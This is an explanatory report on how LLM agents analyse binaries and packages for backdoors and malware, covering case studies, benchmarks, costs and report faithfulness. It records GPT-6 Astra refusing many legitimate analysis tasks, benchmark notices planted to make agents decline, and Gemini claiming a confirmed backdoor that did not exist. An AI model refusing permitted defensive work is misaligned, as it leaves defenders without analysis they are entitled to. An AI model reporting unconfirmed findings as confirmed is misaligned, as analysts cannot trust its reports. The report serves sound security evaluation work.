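BinaryAudit's lighttpd case shows how much a model's verdict depends on following a reference through the code to its end. The backdoor looked for a header called `X-Forwarded-Debug` in each web request, ran its contents as a command and returned the output in the server's reply, so anyone who knew the header's name could control the server. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes.

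The agent began by listing the program's 26 shared libraries, files of code that the server loads. It searched the main program and then the libraries for suspicious strings, such as `/bin/sh`, fixed network addresses and passwords, and found nothing of interest. It then listed the functions each library imports. One library used `popen`, a standard function that runs a command and reads its output. Using Radare2, the agent found that a function named `li_check_debug_header` called `popen`. It decompiled that function, saw how the header reached the command, and finally checked that the server used the function.

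The function's original name made it much easier to judge. The agent called the function suspicious when it learned that a "debug header" function used `popen`, before reading any of its code. The benchmark is supposed to use programs without such names, but this one remained, possibly because a shared library has to keep the names of functions that other files use. In a fully stripped file, the agent would have had to reach the same conclusion from the code alone.

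The dnsmasq backdoor took seven lines of C. Like the earlier example, it passes item 224 of a network message to a command shell. Here the messages are DHCP requests, which devices send to get a network address. Claude Opus 4.6 found the string `/bin/sh` early, traced it to the right function and saw the call that starts the shell. But it concluded that this was the normal code for running scripts when dnsmasq assigns an address, and went on to other functions.

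The explanation was plausible because dnsmasq does run such scripts, but the agent did not check where the command came from. The call took the command from a processor register, `r13`, and a few more steps tracing that register backwards would have led to data copied from a network request. A legitimate script's path comes from the administrator's configuration, whereas this command came from whoever sent the request.

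The agent's knowledge of dnsmasq probably contributed to the error by suggesting an innocent explanation for the suspicious call. An attacker who hides a backdoor in a well-known program can exploit this. A possible safeguard is to require the agent, for every call that runs a command, to state where the command comes from and cite the code that shows this.

Agents also reported backdoors that did not exist. One of the servers reads the option `max-cache-ttl` as a number and never executes it, but Gemini 3 Pro claimed to have confirmed that the option let an attacker run commands. Gemini had identified the option by its index, 312, and then described code that runs a string stored 0x138 bytes into the program's settings. Because 0x138 is 312 in decimal, the model may have connected two unrelated pieces of code.

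Agents struggled to decide where to look in larger programs. A server may contain thousands of functions, while the backdoor takes up perhaps a dozen lines. Grabowski and colleagues saw agents decompile functions almost at random instead of starting with the code that handles network input. Some used up their whole context window on harmless libraries.

### Newer models on unfamiliar programs

The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at reverse engineering than the ones in BinaryAudit. The best evidence is SRE-Bench, described in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote 19 programs from scratch and kept them private so that they could not appear in any model's training data. The programs average about 16,900 lines and include network software, games,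 file compressors, firmware and imitation malware.

Spence and colleagues produced 262 files by compiling the programs with different settings and protecting many of them against analysis. Each file comes with six tasks that software can grade, such as driving an undocumented network protocol through all its stages. A file counts as solved only if the agent completes all six.

The models were tested in two settings. In the public setting, every model used the same simple agent, with its safety restrictions on and a limit of 500 steps. In the unrestricted setting, the models ran in their makers' own agents, without those restrictions or a budget limit.

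| Model | Public: solved, of files graded | Public: share of all 262 | Unrestricted: one attempt | Unrestricted: four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 of 181 (82.3%) | 56.9% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 of 254 (31.5%) | 30.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 of 223 (26.9%) | 22.9% | – | – |
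| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 256 (12.5%) | 12.2% | – | – |

OpenAI publishes almost identical unrestricted results for its two models. Its table gives 12.5% for Claude Opus 5, which matches its result in the public setting, so comparing it with Astra's 88.0% is probably unfair to Opus 5.

GPT-6 Astra refused so many tasks on safety grounds that only 181 of its 262 runs could be graded. At launch, OpenAI planned to allow malware analysis later through Daybreak, a programme that gives defenders less restricted access. A team without that access will get no verdict on some of its files.

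Protection against analysis now has little effect on the best model, GPT-6 Astra, whose average score fell by only 0.10 out of six points in the public setting. The same protection cut Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 to 0.32 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. Spence and colleagues also planted notices asking AI agents to decline the work. Capable agents recognised in one step that these were meaningless, and in one case a notice helped an agent locate the protected code.

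Removing the original names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% but had no effect on GPT-6 Astra. An agent with a weak model may therefore do well on a test where the names remain, as in the lighttpd case, but fail on stripped malware.

### Recovering behaviour and judging intent

A high score on SRE-Bench does not mean that a model gives correct verdicts, because the agent does not have to decide whether a program is malicious and there are no similar-looking benign programs for it to flag by mistake. The malware in the benchmark consists of harmless imitations that simulate behaviours such as ransomware, hidden cryptocurrency mining and spreading to other machines. The agent has to write a tool that removes each behaviour and its traces without damaging the user's data. GPT-6 Astra scored 5.72 of six points on these files in the public setting.

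Recovering a program's behaviour better should still prevent some wrong verdicts. In the dnsmasq case, for example, a stronger model is more likely to trace the source of the command. But some questions, such as who installed a remote management product, can't be answered from the code.

The instructions also have to define success. When Spence and colleagues added one sentence to the malware task explaining how the cleanup would be graded, Claude Opus 5.5's first-attempt success rate over all 262 files rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. Only 64 of the files contain malware, so if the whole gain came from them, their success rate would have risen by about 24 percentage points. A prompt for verdicts likewise needs to define the border between malware and unwanted software.

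The 88.0% rate for one attempt is also a better guide for analysts than the rate for four attempts, which counts a file as solved if any of the four was right. A private grader identifies the right answer, but an analyst with four conflicting reports on a suspicious program has no such grader. GPT-6 Astra gave both right and wrong answers for 69 of the 262 files, and Spence and colleagues did not test whether it could tell which were right.

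### Where investigations stall

Access to tools does not explain why some agents fail. According to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a public leaderboard for the benchmark, agents used disassembly and decompilation in nearly every run, regardless of their score. Grabowski and colleagues found that the leading models could always load a program and run basic commands in Ghidra and Radare2.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which agents fail. They ran nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 88 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which an agent has to recover a hidden text, called a flag, from a program. They divided this work into eight stages and recorded which ones each run reached. Simple rules detected most mechanical steps, such as building a solver. A language model that was not shown the run's outcome judged whether the agent had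 understood the code, and its judgments matched a human expert's in 53 of 60 cases.

The table gives the share of runs that reached five of the stages on the harder of the two puzzle collections, NYU-CTF.

| Stage | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing the structure with a disassembler or decompiler | 64% | 82% |
| Understanding the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognising the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
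| Working out the conditions for a valid input | 49% | 19% |
| Building a solver | 81% | 54% |

Failed agents exposed the program's structure more often than successful ones but understood less of what it did. They repeated commands and re-analysed the whole program, while successful agents went on to write a script that tested their understanding. Failed attempts took six to eight times as long as successful ones, so a long investigation did not indicate a thorough one.

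An agent that stalls on a suspicious file can still answer "benign", and that answer looks the same as one based on a complete analysis. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the failure is visible because the agent finishes without a flag. A system could check for repeated commands and return "undecided" when it finds them.

Benkraouda and colleagues also retried failed runs with a larger budget, more rounds of planning or an instruction not to give up. Only 10% to 15% of the failures became successes. They conclude that the models lacked competence rather than resources. Some of this gain may be luck, because each model had only one attempt at each puzzle and some failures would have succeeded on an identical second try.

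Other results suggest that the conclusion does not always hold. The larger budget in that test was $5 per puzzle, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used about $42 per file in the public SRE-Bench test. In the unrestricted setting, Sol solved 5.8% of the files at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at the maximum. But Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on the puzzles as its effort increased. A team should test several effort settings on its own files before deciding that a model is too weak.

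*Reveree* also examined how much models rely on memory. Given only the descriptions of the 27 puzzles in picoCTF, the easier collection, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced two complete flags. None of the models did this for NYU-CTF. Benkraouda and colleagues then renamed the NYU-CTF puzzles that each model had solved and ran them again. Scores fell by 7.7 points for Opus 4.7, 18.8 for the coding model Codex and 30.0 for GPT-5. Part of these drops is probably chance, because the models might have failed some puzzles on a second attempt even with the old names.

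An experiment by Spence and colleagues shows the effect of familiarity more directly. They changed about 200 lines of gzip, a public compression program, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both solved all eight compiled versions for less than $3 each. On a private compressor of realistic size, Sol solved seven of eight and GPT-5.5 solved three. Much malware reuses published code, so an agent may do well on a variant of a known family and much worse on something new.

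### An analyst's trial

*Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026) is a case report by an analyst with eleven years of experience who works at G DATA, a German security vendor. The analyst set up two virtual machines on an old laptop. One held the agents and static analysis tools. The other ran Windows, isolated from the internet, so that the agents could execute malware on it. The trial began with GPT 5.1, GPT 5.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the analyst later also used Claude Opus.

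The models differed even on an easy sample, an Office document that exploited a flaw in an old equation editor. GPT 5.1-mini classified it as clean because it contained no macros, the small programs that Office documents can carry. The model also reported a suspicious web address, which was the website of its analysis tool, printed at the top of the tool's output. GPT 5.1 flagged the document as unusual but identified nothing malicious until the analyst told it to look for the exploit. Sonnet 4.6 flagged a possible exploit and gave the right verdict without help, but it could not find the address of the next download until the analyst suggested emulating the hidden code (running it in a simulated processor). The analyst could give these hints only because of an earlier analysis of the same file.

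The agents were far more impressive on a harder sample. The analyst had needed about six hours to work out how it encrypted its files and write a script to decrypt them. GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced a working script in about 30 minutes. Their scripts, unlike the analyst's, did not handle similar samples, but even with an hour for checking and improving the result, the agents saved a lot of time. In another case, an agent found a revealing project name that the analyst had missed while studying the same application of ten thousand files in detail a year earlier.

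The written reports were much less reliable. Even after the model had checked its work five times, G DATA found frequent mistakes in important details, such as where the malware installs itself and the addresses and file names that identify it. Verdicts were the weakest part. The models often misjudged how much a finding mattered, and when they had access to VirusTotal they mostly repeated the antivirus scanners' conclusions. Telling them not to use those results helped only partly. G DATA's analysts mainly receive files on which scanners and other automation have already failed, so a copied verdict is useless to them. A test should also deny the agent access to scanner results, or it will partly measure the scanners.

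The trial gives no error rates, and the analyst used familiar samples to make checking easier. Newer models have since overtaken some of those tested. However, the contrast between scripts and verdicts has a cause that does not depend on the model. A decryption script either works on the sample or fails, so the agent can correct it until it works. The analyst therefore recommends asking agents for scripts that unpack files or extract addresses, in addition to reports. Someone still needs to check the code briefly, because a script might just print an address that the model invented.

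## Working out what verdicts cost

Providers charge for tokens, so a team can estimate the price of a verdict before running anything. One call costs its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens times the output price. A file that needs several calls costs the sum:

cost per file = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The cost of a verdict also includes failed calls. In the Python study by Ryan and colleagues, 30% of the responses were unusable, so a team that repeated such calls until it got a usable answer would make 1.43 calls per verdict on average.

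### Prices in December 2026

Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list these prices in dollars per million tokens. The two middle columns apply to caching, explained below.

| Model | Input | Writing to the cache | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 12.50 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
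| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 2.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all four models, and providers bill a model's reasoning as output. For a short program, the answer can therefore cost more than the code. The median malicious sample in Efe and Raina's collection is about 3,200 tokens long. Judging it with a 1,000-token answer costs 6.6 cents on Fable 5.2, including 4 cents for the answer, and less than a tenth of a cent on Haiku 5.5.

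### Why agents cost more

A model retains nothing between calls, so the software around an agent resends the whole record at every step. If an agent takes 60 steps and each adds 4,000 tokens, the first call sends 4,000 tokens, the second 8,000 and the last 240,000. The total is 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 60), or 7.32 million tokens, about thirty times the length of the final record. For *n* steps of *d* tokens each, the total is *d* × *n* × (*n* + 1) / 2, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input.

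Caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges much less to read it again. In the example, the agent writes 240,000 tokens to the cache and reads 7.08 million from it. On Fable 5.2, the input then costs $3.82, compared with $58.56 without caching.

The saving from caching depends on how the agent runs. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and an analysis tool can easily take longer. If the cache expires when the record has reached 200,000 tokens, writing the record to the cache again costs $2. A one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price to write, which would add $1.44 to this run. The cached text also has to match the beginning of the new prompt, so if the agent replaces old material with a summary, it has to cache everything after the change again.

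### Three procedures priced

This example uses a program of 500 functions whose pseudo-C averages 400 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens in total. In a single pass, the model reads all of it and writes 1,000 tokens. In the summary method, the model reads each function with 200 tokens of instructions and writes a 60-token description, and a final call produces a verdict from the 500 descriptions. The agent is the one described above, and the model writes 500 of the 4,000 tokens in each step.

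| Procedure | Input tokens | Output tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 200,000 | 1,000 | $1.64 | $0.10 |
| Summaries, then a verdict | 330,000 | 31,000 | $3.88 | $0.05 |
| Agent without caching | 7,320,000 | 30,000 | $59.76 | $3.19 |
| Agent with caching | 7,320,000 | 30,000 | $5.02 | $0.46 |

Summaries cost more than a single pass on Fable because they repeat the instructions 500 times and produce far more output. On Haiku, they cost half as much as a single pass because every prompt stays below the 100,000-token threshold. Combining the models is often better. If Haiku writes the summaries and Fable gives the verdict, judging the file costs $0.33.

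The threshold also affects Haiku when it runs as an agent, because each call from the 26th step on exceeds 100,000 tokens and costs five times as much per token. At the single rate that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Luna, the same run with caching would cost $0.12.

With caching, the agent costs three times as much as the single pass on Fable, although both take in about the same amount of text. An agent that reached its answer in 15 steps would cost $0.98, less than the single pass. The cost depends more on the length of the investigation, which is hard to predict, than on the size of the program. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $42 per file in the public SRE-Bench test, eight times the estimate here.

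Reasoning can also raise the price of a single pass. If Fable wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the cost would rise from $1.64 to $2.44.

Anthropic charges half price for requests submitted as a batch, and OpenAI also lists a half-price tier. Batching suits single passes and function summaries, but an agent cannot submit its steps together because each depends on the previous result. Caching makes majority votes cheaper. Five separate passes over the example program would cost $8.20 on Fable, but only $2.36 if the first call stores the prompt and the other four read it.

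### MalTotal's bill

Zhao and colleagues give detailed cost figures for MalTotal, their slicing system. They ran it on 2,168 GitHub repositories containing 118,200 source files and compared it with two less selective ways of feeding code to the same model, DeepSeek-V3.

| What the model read | Tokens | Token cost | Time per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| All source files | 319.5 million | $86.25 | 252 seconds |
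| Files with sensitive calls | 118.0 million | $31.87 | 124 seconds |
| Slices | 19.2 million | $5.19 | 140 seconds |

Slicing reduced the number of tokens by 94%. It took slightly longer than sending whole suspicious files, because extracting the slices took 53 seconds per repository and shortened the model's running time by only about 38 seconds.

The published costs assume $0.27 per million for all tokens, although output tokens usually cost more, and they exclude the cost of the computer that did the slicing. If parsing and slicing kept one processor core busy at $0.045 an hour, the rate that *CASHEWS* assumes, they would add about $2.54 to the $5.19.

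How much money slicing saves depends on the model. At Fable 5.2's input price, the full files would cost $2,556 and the slices $154. At Haiku's lower rate, slicing would save about $30 for the whole collection, which may not justify the effort of building and maintaining a slicer for several languages. The slices would still have higher recall.

MalTotal also saves work across projects by asking the model to describe each third-party library function once, then reusing the description in other projects that use the same version. By the end of their tests, Zhao and colleagues had stored descriptions of 27,746 functions, of which 694 were sensitive. A system for compiled programs could do the same with recognised library code, and look up the hash (a digital fingerprint) of each new file to avoid judging the same file twice.

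### The cost of one confirmed find

Zhao and colleagues then ran MalTotal on more than 120,000 repositories with 7.3 million files. The repositories came from a list of those with suspicious popularity, such as purchased stars, so malware was probably more common among them than on GitHub as a whole. The run used 1.255 billion tokens and cost about $338. Two researchers reviewed the 1,553 flagged repositories, and a more senior one settled disagreements.

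| Result of the review | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Confirmed malicious and previously unknown | 564 |
| False positives | 502 |
| Declared themselves security research, penetration testing or malware collections | 487 |

Many of the false positives were legitimate remote administration tools and system monitors, for which the verdict depends on consent. But the model may have interpreted the code in the 487 self-declared repositories correctly. If only the 564 confirmed cases count as finds, MalTotal's precision was 36%.

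Two hundred of the confirmed repositories were in C or C++, which Zhao and colleagues list among the languages they still have to add. It is unclear how the system flagged them.

The token bill amounts to 60 cents per confirmed find. A fuller formula includes the reviewers:

cost per find = (token bill + flagged files × review cost per file) / confirmed finds

Zhao and colleagues don't report how long the review took, but it can be estimated from another study. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three experts spent a total of about 287 hours checking 7,787 packages that other sources had labelled malicious, or 2.2 minutes per package. At that speed, reviewing 1,553 repositories would take 57 hours and cost about $5,700, assuming $100 an hour. Each find would then cost $10.75, with 94% of that going to reviewers.

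That estimate is probably low. The three experts in the npm study spent a combined 2.2 minutes, and detection tools had already marked the lines to look at. If two reviewers each needed 20 minutes per repository, each find would cost about $184. The tokens would cost as much as the reviewers only if one person spent less than eight seconds on each flagged repository.

A more expensive model can therefore pay for itself by raising fewer false alarms. In this run, reviewers checked an average of 2.75 repositories for each confirmed find. If a better model had made the same finds with 72% precision, reviewers would have had about 770 fewer repositories to check, saving about $2,800 at the faster review speed. But the $338 paid only for the finds, and nobody checked the other 118,000 or so repositories for malware that MalTotal missed.

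### Preprocessing large files

npm is the main public repository for JavaScript packages, and some of its files are so long that scanners skip them. In June 2026, attackers compromised a package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads and hid their code in a list of 1,338,787 numbers, which made a 4.5 MB file. Obfuscation also raises the cost of files that do fit. *CASHEWS* (September 2026) shows a one-line program that prints a greeting, which grows from 6 tokens to 790 after an ordinary obfuscation tool has processed it. An attacker thus has some control over the defender's bill, and a system needs a spending limit per file. A file that reaches the limit should count as undecided.

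CASHEWS is a preprocessor that researchers, mostly at the security company Socket, built to shorten such files before a model reads them.

1. It decodes obfuscated text repeatedly, because one layer may hide another.
2. It separates the modules that developers have bundled into one file, as well as any program hidden in a string.
3. It slices the code back from sensitive operations, but leaves the file whole if it sees a risk of losing something important.
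4. It shortens long names, strings and lists.

If the result is still too long, a fallback selects the three parts with the most sensitive operations and asks the model about each separately. The test used 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens each, 166 of them malicious. Any file the model could not read counted as benign, as it would in practice. The table gives the results of single-pass verdicts.

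| Model and input | Files read | Malware missed | Benign files flagged | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original files | 69.7% | 34.9% | 0.0% | $6.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, preprocessed | 78.5% | 26.5% | 0.0% | $5.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with the fallback | 100% | 19.3% | 0.0% | $12.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, original files | 69.7% | 34.3% | 0.0% | $4.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, preprocessed | 78.5% | 24.1% | 0.3% | $4.34 |
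| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the fallback | 100% | 15.7% | 0.9% | $9.34 |

The paper reports a net saving of 34.6% and coverage of nearly all files, but a team does not get both at once. Preprocessing alone reduced Luna's bill by only 8%, because the model could then read more files. The fallback extended coverage to nearly all files but almost doubled the bill.

The fallback was still worth the extra money. With it, Luna found about 26 more malicious files for $5.81, or 22 cents each. In some of the remaining misses, the malicious code was in a part that ranked fourth or lower.

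Preprocessing took a median of 30 seconds per file, and about three minutes for files above 250,000 tokens. It is not worth applying to every file. Across all 4,884 files in the collection, most of them small, preprocessing without the fallback raised Luna's miss rate from 7.3% to 8.5%. For files under 1,000 tokens, the processor time cost slightly more than the tokens that preprocessing saved.

Some scanners have the model write a report, criticise it and then choose the best version. This workflow gave little benefit for its cost. On the large files with the original input, it raised the cost of running Luna from $6.26 to $50.37 and lowered the miss rate from 34.9% to 28.3%. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed more malware with this workflow than with a single pass.

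### A cheap check before the model

In a tiered pipeline, a cheap check screens every file and the model sees only those that the check flags. The average cost becomes:

cost per file = cost of the first check + share flagged × cost of the model's verdict

If a first check costs almost nothing and only the 3% of files it flags go to the model, the total cost falls by about 97%. The model can also clear files that the check flagged wrongly, but it never receives the malware that the check missed. The pipeline's recall is the check's recall times the share of flagged malware that the model confirms, so it cannot exceed the check's recall.

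Guo and colleagues provide figures for such a pipeline from tests of npm detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 popular benign packages. Packj's static mode flags packages that call sensitive functions. GuardDog, a free tool from the monitoring company Datadog, matches patterns and traces data from sensitive sources to the network. The two detectors based on language models used GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI has the model criticise its own reports, while IntelGuard first retrieves descriptions of similar known malware.

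| Detector | Precision | Recall | Seconds per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | 50.4% | 98.7% | – |
| GuardDog | 97.0% | 89.9% | 2.55 |
| SocketAI, rebuilt from its paper | 98.2% | 44.4% | 146 |
| IntelGuard | 98.2% | 93.8% | – |
| GuardDog and IntelGuard must agree | 99.5% | 86.3% | – |

The last row also describes a pipeline in which IntelGuard judges only the packages that GuardDog flags, since both tools must flag a package to raise an alarm. Compared with IntelGuard alone, this pipeline would raise about 79 fewer false alarms but miss about 480 more malicious packages. Guo and colleagues recommend tiers to limit cost, but by their own figures this pipeline would lower recall by 7.5 points.

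IntelGuard's lead calls for some caution, partly because five of the researchers behind the comparison also built IntelGuard, which they describe in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026). IntelGuard's knowledge base also draws on published reports about malicious packages listed in OSV, a public vulnerability database. The comparison took some of its malware from OSV, so the knowledge base may have included descriptions of some test packages.

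In a stream of 10,000 packages, 100 of them malicious, GuardDog would flag 90 malicious and about 243 benign packages at the error rates in the comparison. Sending those 333 to Fable 5.2 at $1.64 each would cost about $546, while sending all 10,000 would cost $16,400. If the model took as long as SocketAI, screening with GuardDog first would cut the average time per package from 146 seconds to about 7. The real share of false alarms may be lower, because popular packages are larger than most and set off more false alarms.

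Ten malicious packages would go undetected, and some kinds are much more likely to be missed than others. GuardDog found more than 94% of the packages that steal data or run shell commands, but only 7% of those that generate and run code at runtime. An attacker can download GuardDog and test a package against it before publishing.

Lowering the first check's threshold would let less malware through, and the model can clear the extra false alarms, but the model has to read every package that the first check flags. Packj would catch nearly all the malware, but it flagged about 86% of the benign packages, so the model would have to read almost everything. Spot-checking a random 1% of the 9,667 cleared packages would cost about $159 on Fable, and the sample would include one of the ten missed packages only about one time in ten.

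A cheap language model now makes a plausible first check. In the *CASHEWS* tests, GPT-5.6 Luna judged 4,884 npm files in a single pass for $8.73. At that rate, 10,000 similar files would cost about $18. The model missed 7.3% of the malware and flagged almost no benign files, but the test used different files from the GuardDog comparison, so the miss rates are not directly comparable. Compiled programs produce much longer text, and the false alarm rates that Chawla and Prasad measured on pseudo-C suggest that more files would go on to the second tier.

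### Time and throughput

Money is often the smaller constraint for a service with a steady stream of files. The number of analyses that must run at once is:

parallel analyses = files per day × seconds per file / 86,400

If each file takes 146 seconds, analyzing 10,000 files a day requires 17 analyses running in parallel. VirusTotal's two million files a day would require nearly 3,400. MalTotal took 140 seconds per repository, so its large run would have taken 195 days if it had handled one repository at a time. Android apps in MalEval took 31 minutes each.

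A verdict's usefulness also depends on how quickly it arrives. An npm package can run its installation script as soon as someone installs it, so a verdict that arrives an hour after publication protects only later users. An hour hardly matters for a file in an analyst's queue, so half-price batches are a sensible choice there. For urgent files, Anthropic's fast mode lets Fable 5.2 produce output up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, but it does not speed up a decompiler or a sandbox.

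### Hosted and local models

All the prices above are for hosted models, so the code leaves the team's computers. Decompiled files can contain a customer's proprietary software, passwords or the names of internal servers, and a contract may forbid sending them to another company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the provider must, by default, keep data from use of the model for 30 days for safety monitoring. Eligible customers can arrange for none to be kept. Anthropic charges 10% more to process data only in the United States, and OpenAI charges 10% more to keep data in a chosen region.

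Hosted models may also decline security work or pass it to another model. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a cybersecurity query, most of Anthropic's applications send it to the older Opus 4.8, but teams that call the model from their own software must set up this fallback themselves. A system should therefore record which model produced each verdict, or its error rates will combine results from two models. Anthropic lets verified security teams apply for fuller access to some models, including Opus 5.5 but not Fable 5.2. OpenAI offers approved teams GPT-6 Cyber at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra.

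A local model runs on the team's own hardware, so the files stay in-house and no provider can change the model or filter its answers. But the team must use open-weight models, which are some months behind the best hosted ones, though the gap can be small for narrow tasks. When Zhao and colleagues tested different models in MalTotal, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.5 to 2.1 points lower in F1 than GPT-4o in four programming languages and 2.8 points higher in PHP. But they paid a provider to run DeepSeek-V3, and a team hosting a model of that size would need a large server.

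Local processing has a price per token too:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine / millions of tokens processed per hour

If a suitable machine costs $4 an hour, it would have to process 40 million tokens an hour, about 11,000 a second, around the clock to match Haiku 5.5's input price of $0.10 per million tokens. A machine that sits idle overnight costs twice as much per token as one that runs constantly. A team with few files will therefore seldom save money by running a model locally, and usually does so for confidentiality.

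A team can also split the work by screening everything with a local model or a conventional detector and sending only the files it is allowed to share to a hosted model. Guo and colleagues found that two conventional detectors together, running entirely offline, reached an F1 of 95.15% on their npm packages. For confidential files that the local tools cannot settle, the remaining options are a human analyst or a hosted service that agrees to keep no data.

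## Checking the evidence behind a verdict

Most systems return a verdict and a report explaining it. A reviewer should check whether the code cited in the report exists, whether it does what the report claims, and whether that behaviour shows the file is malicious. Suppose a report concludes that a file is malware because `FUN_00401a30` closes antivirus programs. Software can immediately confirm that the decompiler's output contains a function of that name, but someone has to read the function and the list of process names at address 00406020 to confirm what it does. Even if the claim is correct, the file may not be malware, because an antivirus company's own uninstaller might close the same programs.

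Models seem to make most of their mistakes about what the code is for. Researchers testing *AsmRAG* (2026), a system that compares a program's functions with those of known malware, checked 2,148 claims from 500 explanations against the assembly code. The invented claims were mostly about behaviour and almost never about low-level mechanics, so a reviewer who confirms only the instructions quoted in a report is checking the part least likely to be wrong.

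### Why a fluent explanation may not be the reason

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, notes that a plausible explanation need not be faithful, and cites two experiments on language models in general. Turpin and others showed that a model's explanation can omit factors that influenced its answer. Lanham and others altered models' written reasoning and found that how much the answers depended on it varied widely by task and model.

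In some systems, the language model's explanation cannot be the reason for the verdict, because another component decides it. *AsmRAG* flags a program when a large enough share of its functions resemble known malware. Once a program is flagged, a language model receives one representative function and its closest known match, and describes what the two have in common. This description may help an analyst.

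Fluency is also weak evidence of accuracy. In *LCC-LLM*, Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write malware reports and scored how close its answers were in meaning to reference answers, with 1 as the maximum. When asked to name the malware family, the model scored 0.655 but never gave the right name, usually printing the word "classification" instead. When asked to list the matching MITRE ATT&CK techniques, it scored 0.761 for similarity, but its F1 for the exact techniques was only 0.426.

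### How MalEval tests a report

MalEval, the Android benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, measures the three questions separately. They published it in October 2026 and tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. The benchmark has 255 apps, of which 25 are benign and 230 are malware from 56 families. Security companies had described this malware in 62 reports, which serve as the reference. Each model read its own function summaries, prepared as described earlier, and wrote a structured report. The scoring covers four tasks, modelled on an analyst's work:

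1. rank the functions that matter above the rest;
2. extract pieces of evidence and name the functions that support each one;
3. combine the evidence into behaviours, such as remote control or theft of bank data;
4. decide whether the app is malicious and, if so, which of six categories it belongs to.

Free text is hard to compare, so Zheng and colleagues reduced each piece of evidence to a triplet of action, asset and target. The action is one of 16 verbs, the asset is one of 20 things acted upon, and the target is one of 13 places or systems involved. For example, (SEND, CALL_LOGS, C2_SERVER) means that the app sends the user's call history to a command-and-control server, the machine an attacker uses to control the malware. GPT-5 translated the 62 expert reports into triplets and behaviour labels. Four researchers then checked the result and corrected 11 targets, 8 assets and 9 behaviours.

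To compare a model's triplet with an expert's, the benchmark gives each part 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

score = 0.6 × action + 0.3 × asset + 0.1 × target

Two triplets count as the same evidence if their score is at least 0.8. Matching action and asset gives 0.9, action and target 0.7, and asset and target 0.4, so both the action and the asset must match, and the target never changes the outcome. Labels with very similar meanings, such as SMS and CALL_LOGS, count as equal. Each triplet can match only one other, and the benchmark calculates F1 from the matches.

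### What the models got right

The table gives the scores in percent. Software checked whether the functions a model cited were in its input, and three other language models judged whether those functions supported the claim. The last three columns are F1 scores against the expert reports.

| Model | Cited functions exist | Cited functions support the claim | Evidence | Behaviours | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
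| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 | 86.6 | 30.0 | 60.5 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 26.6 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.9 | 92.1 | 24.2 | 67.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.6 | 82.7 | 19.8 | 54.7 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.7 | 69.4 | 19.1 | 55.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 92.6 | 77.5 | 12.4 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 58.3 | 6.9 | 36.4 | 11.6 |

The models usually cited functions that were relevant to their claims, with scores of 58% to 92%, but their evidence matched the experts' with an F1 of only 7% to 30%. Strict scoring explains part of this gap. If the expert wrote that an app steals credentials and the model wrote that it sends them, the model gets no credit unless the benchmark treats the two verbs as equal. The behaviour scores, which use only twelve broad labels, are less affected by such differences and are at least about twice as high.

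The seven models confirmed between 78% and 98% of the malicious apps, but often did so while missing most of the evidence in the expert report. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model's report is correct.

Assigning malware to a category was the hardest part, with a best F1 of 32.9%. Claude and Gemini miscategorized all 32 rootkits, and DeepSeek-R1 got one right. They usually answered "trojan", a broad class of malware that poses as something harmless. The three models also miscategorized 74% to 87% of the malware that steals bank data. In one rootkit, DeepSeek-R1 found the code that gains control of the device but still classified the app as spyware. Such an error could mislead the response team even though the "malicious" verdict was correct.

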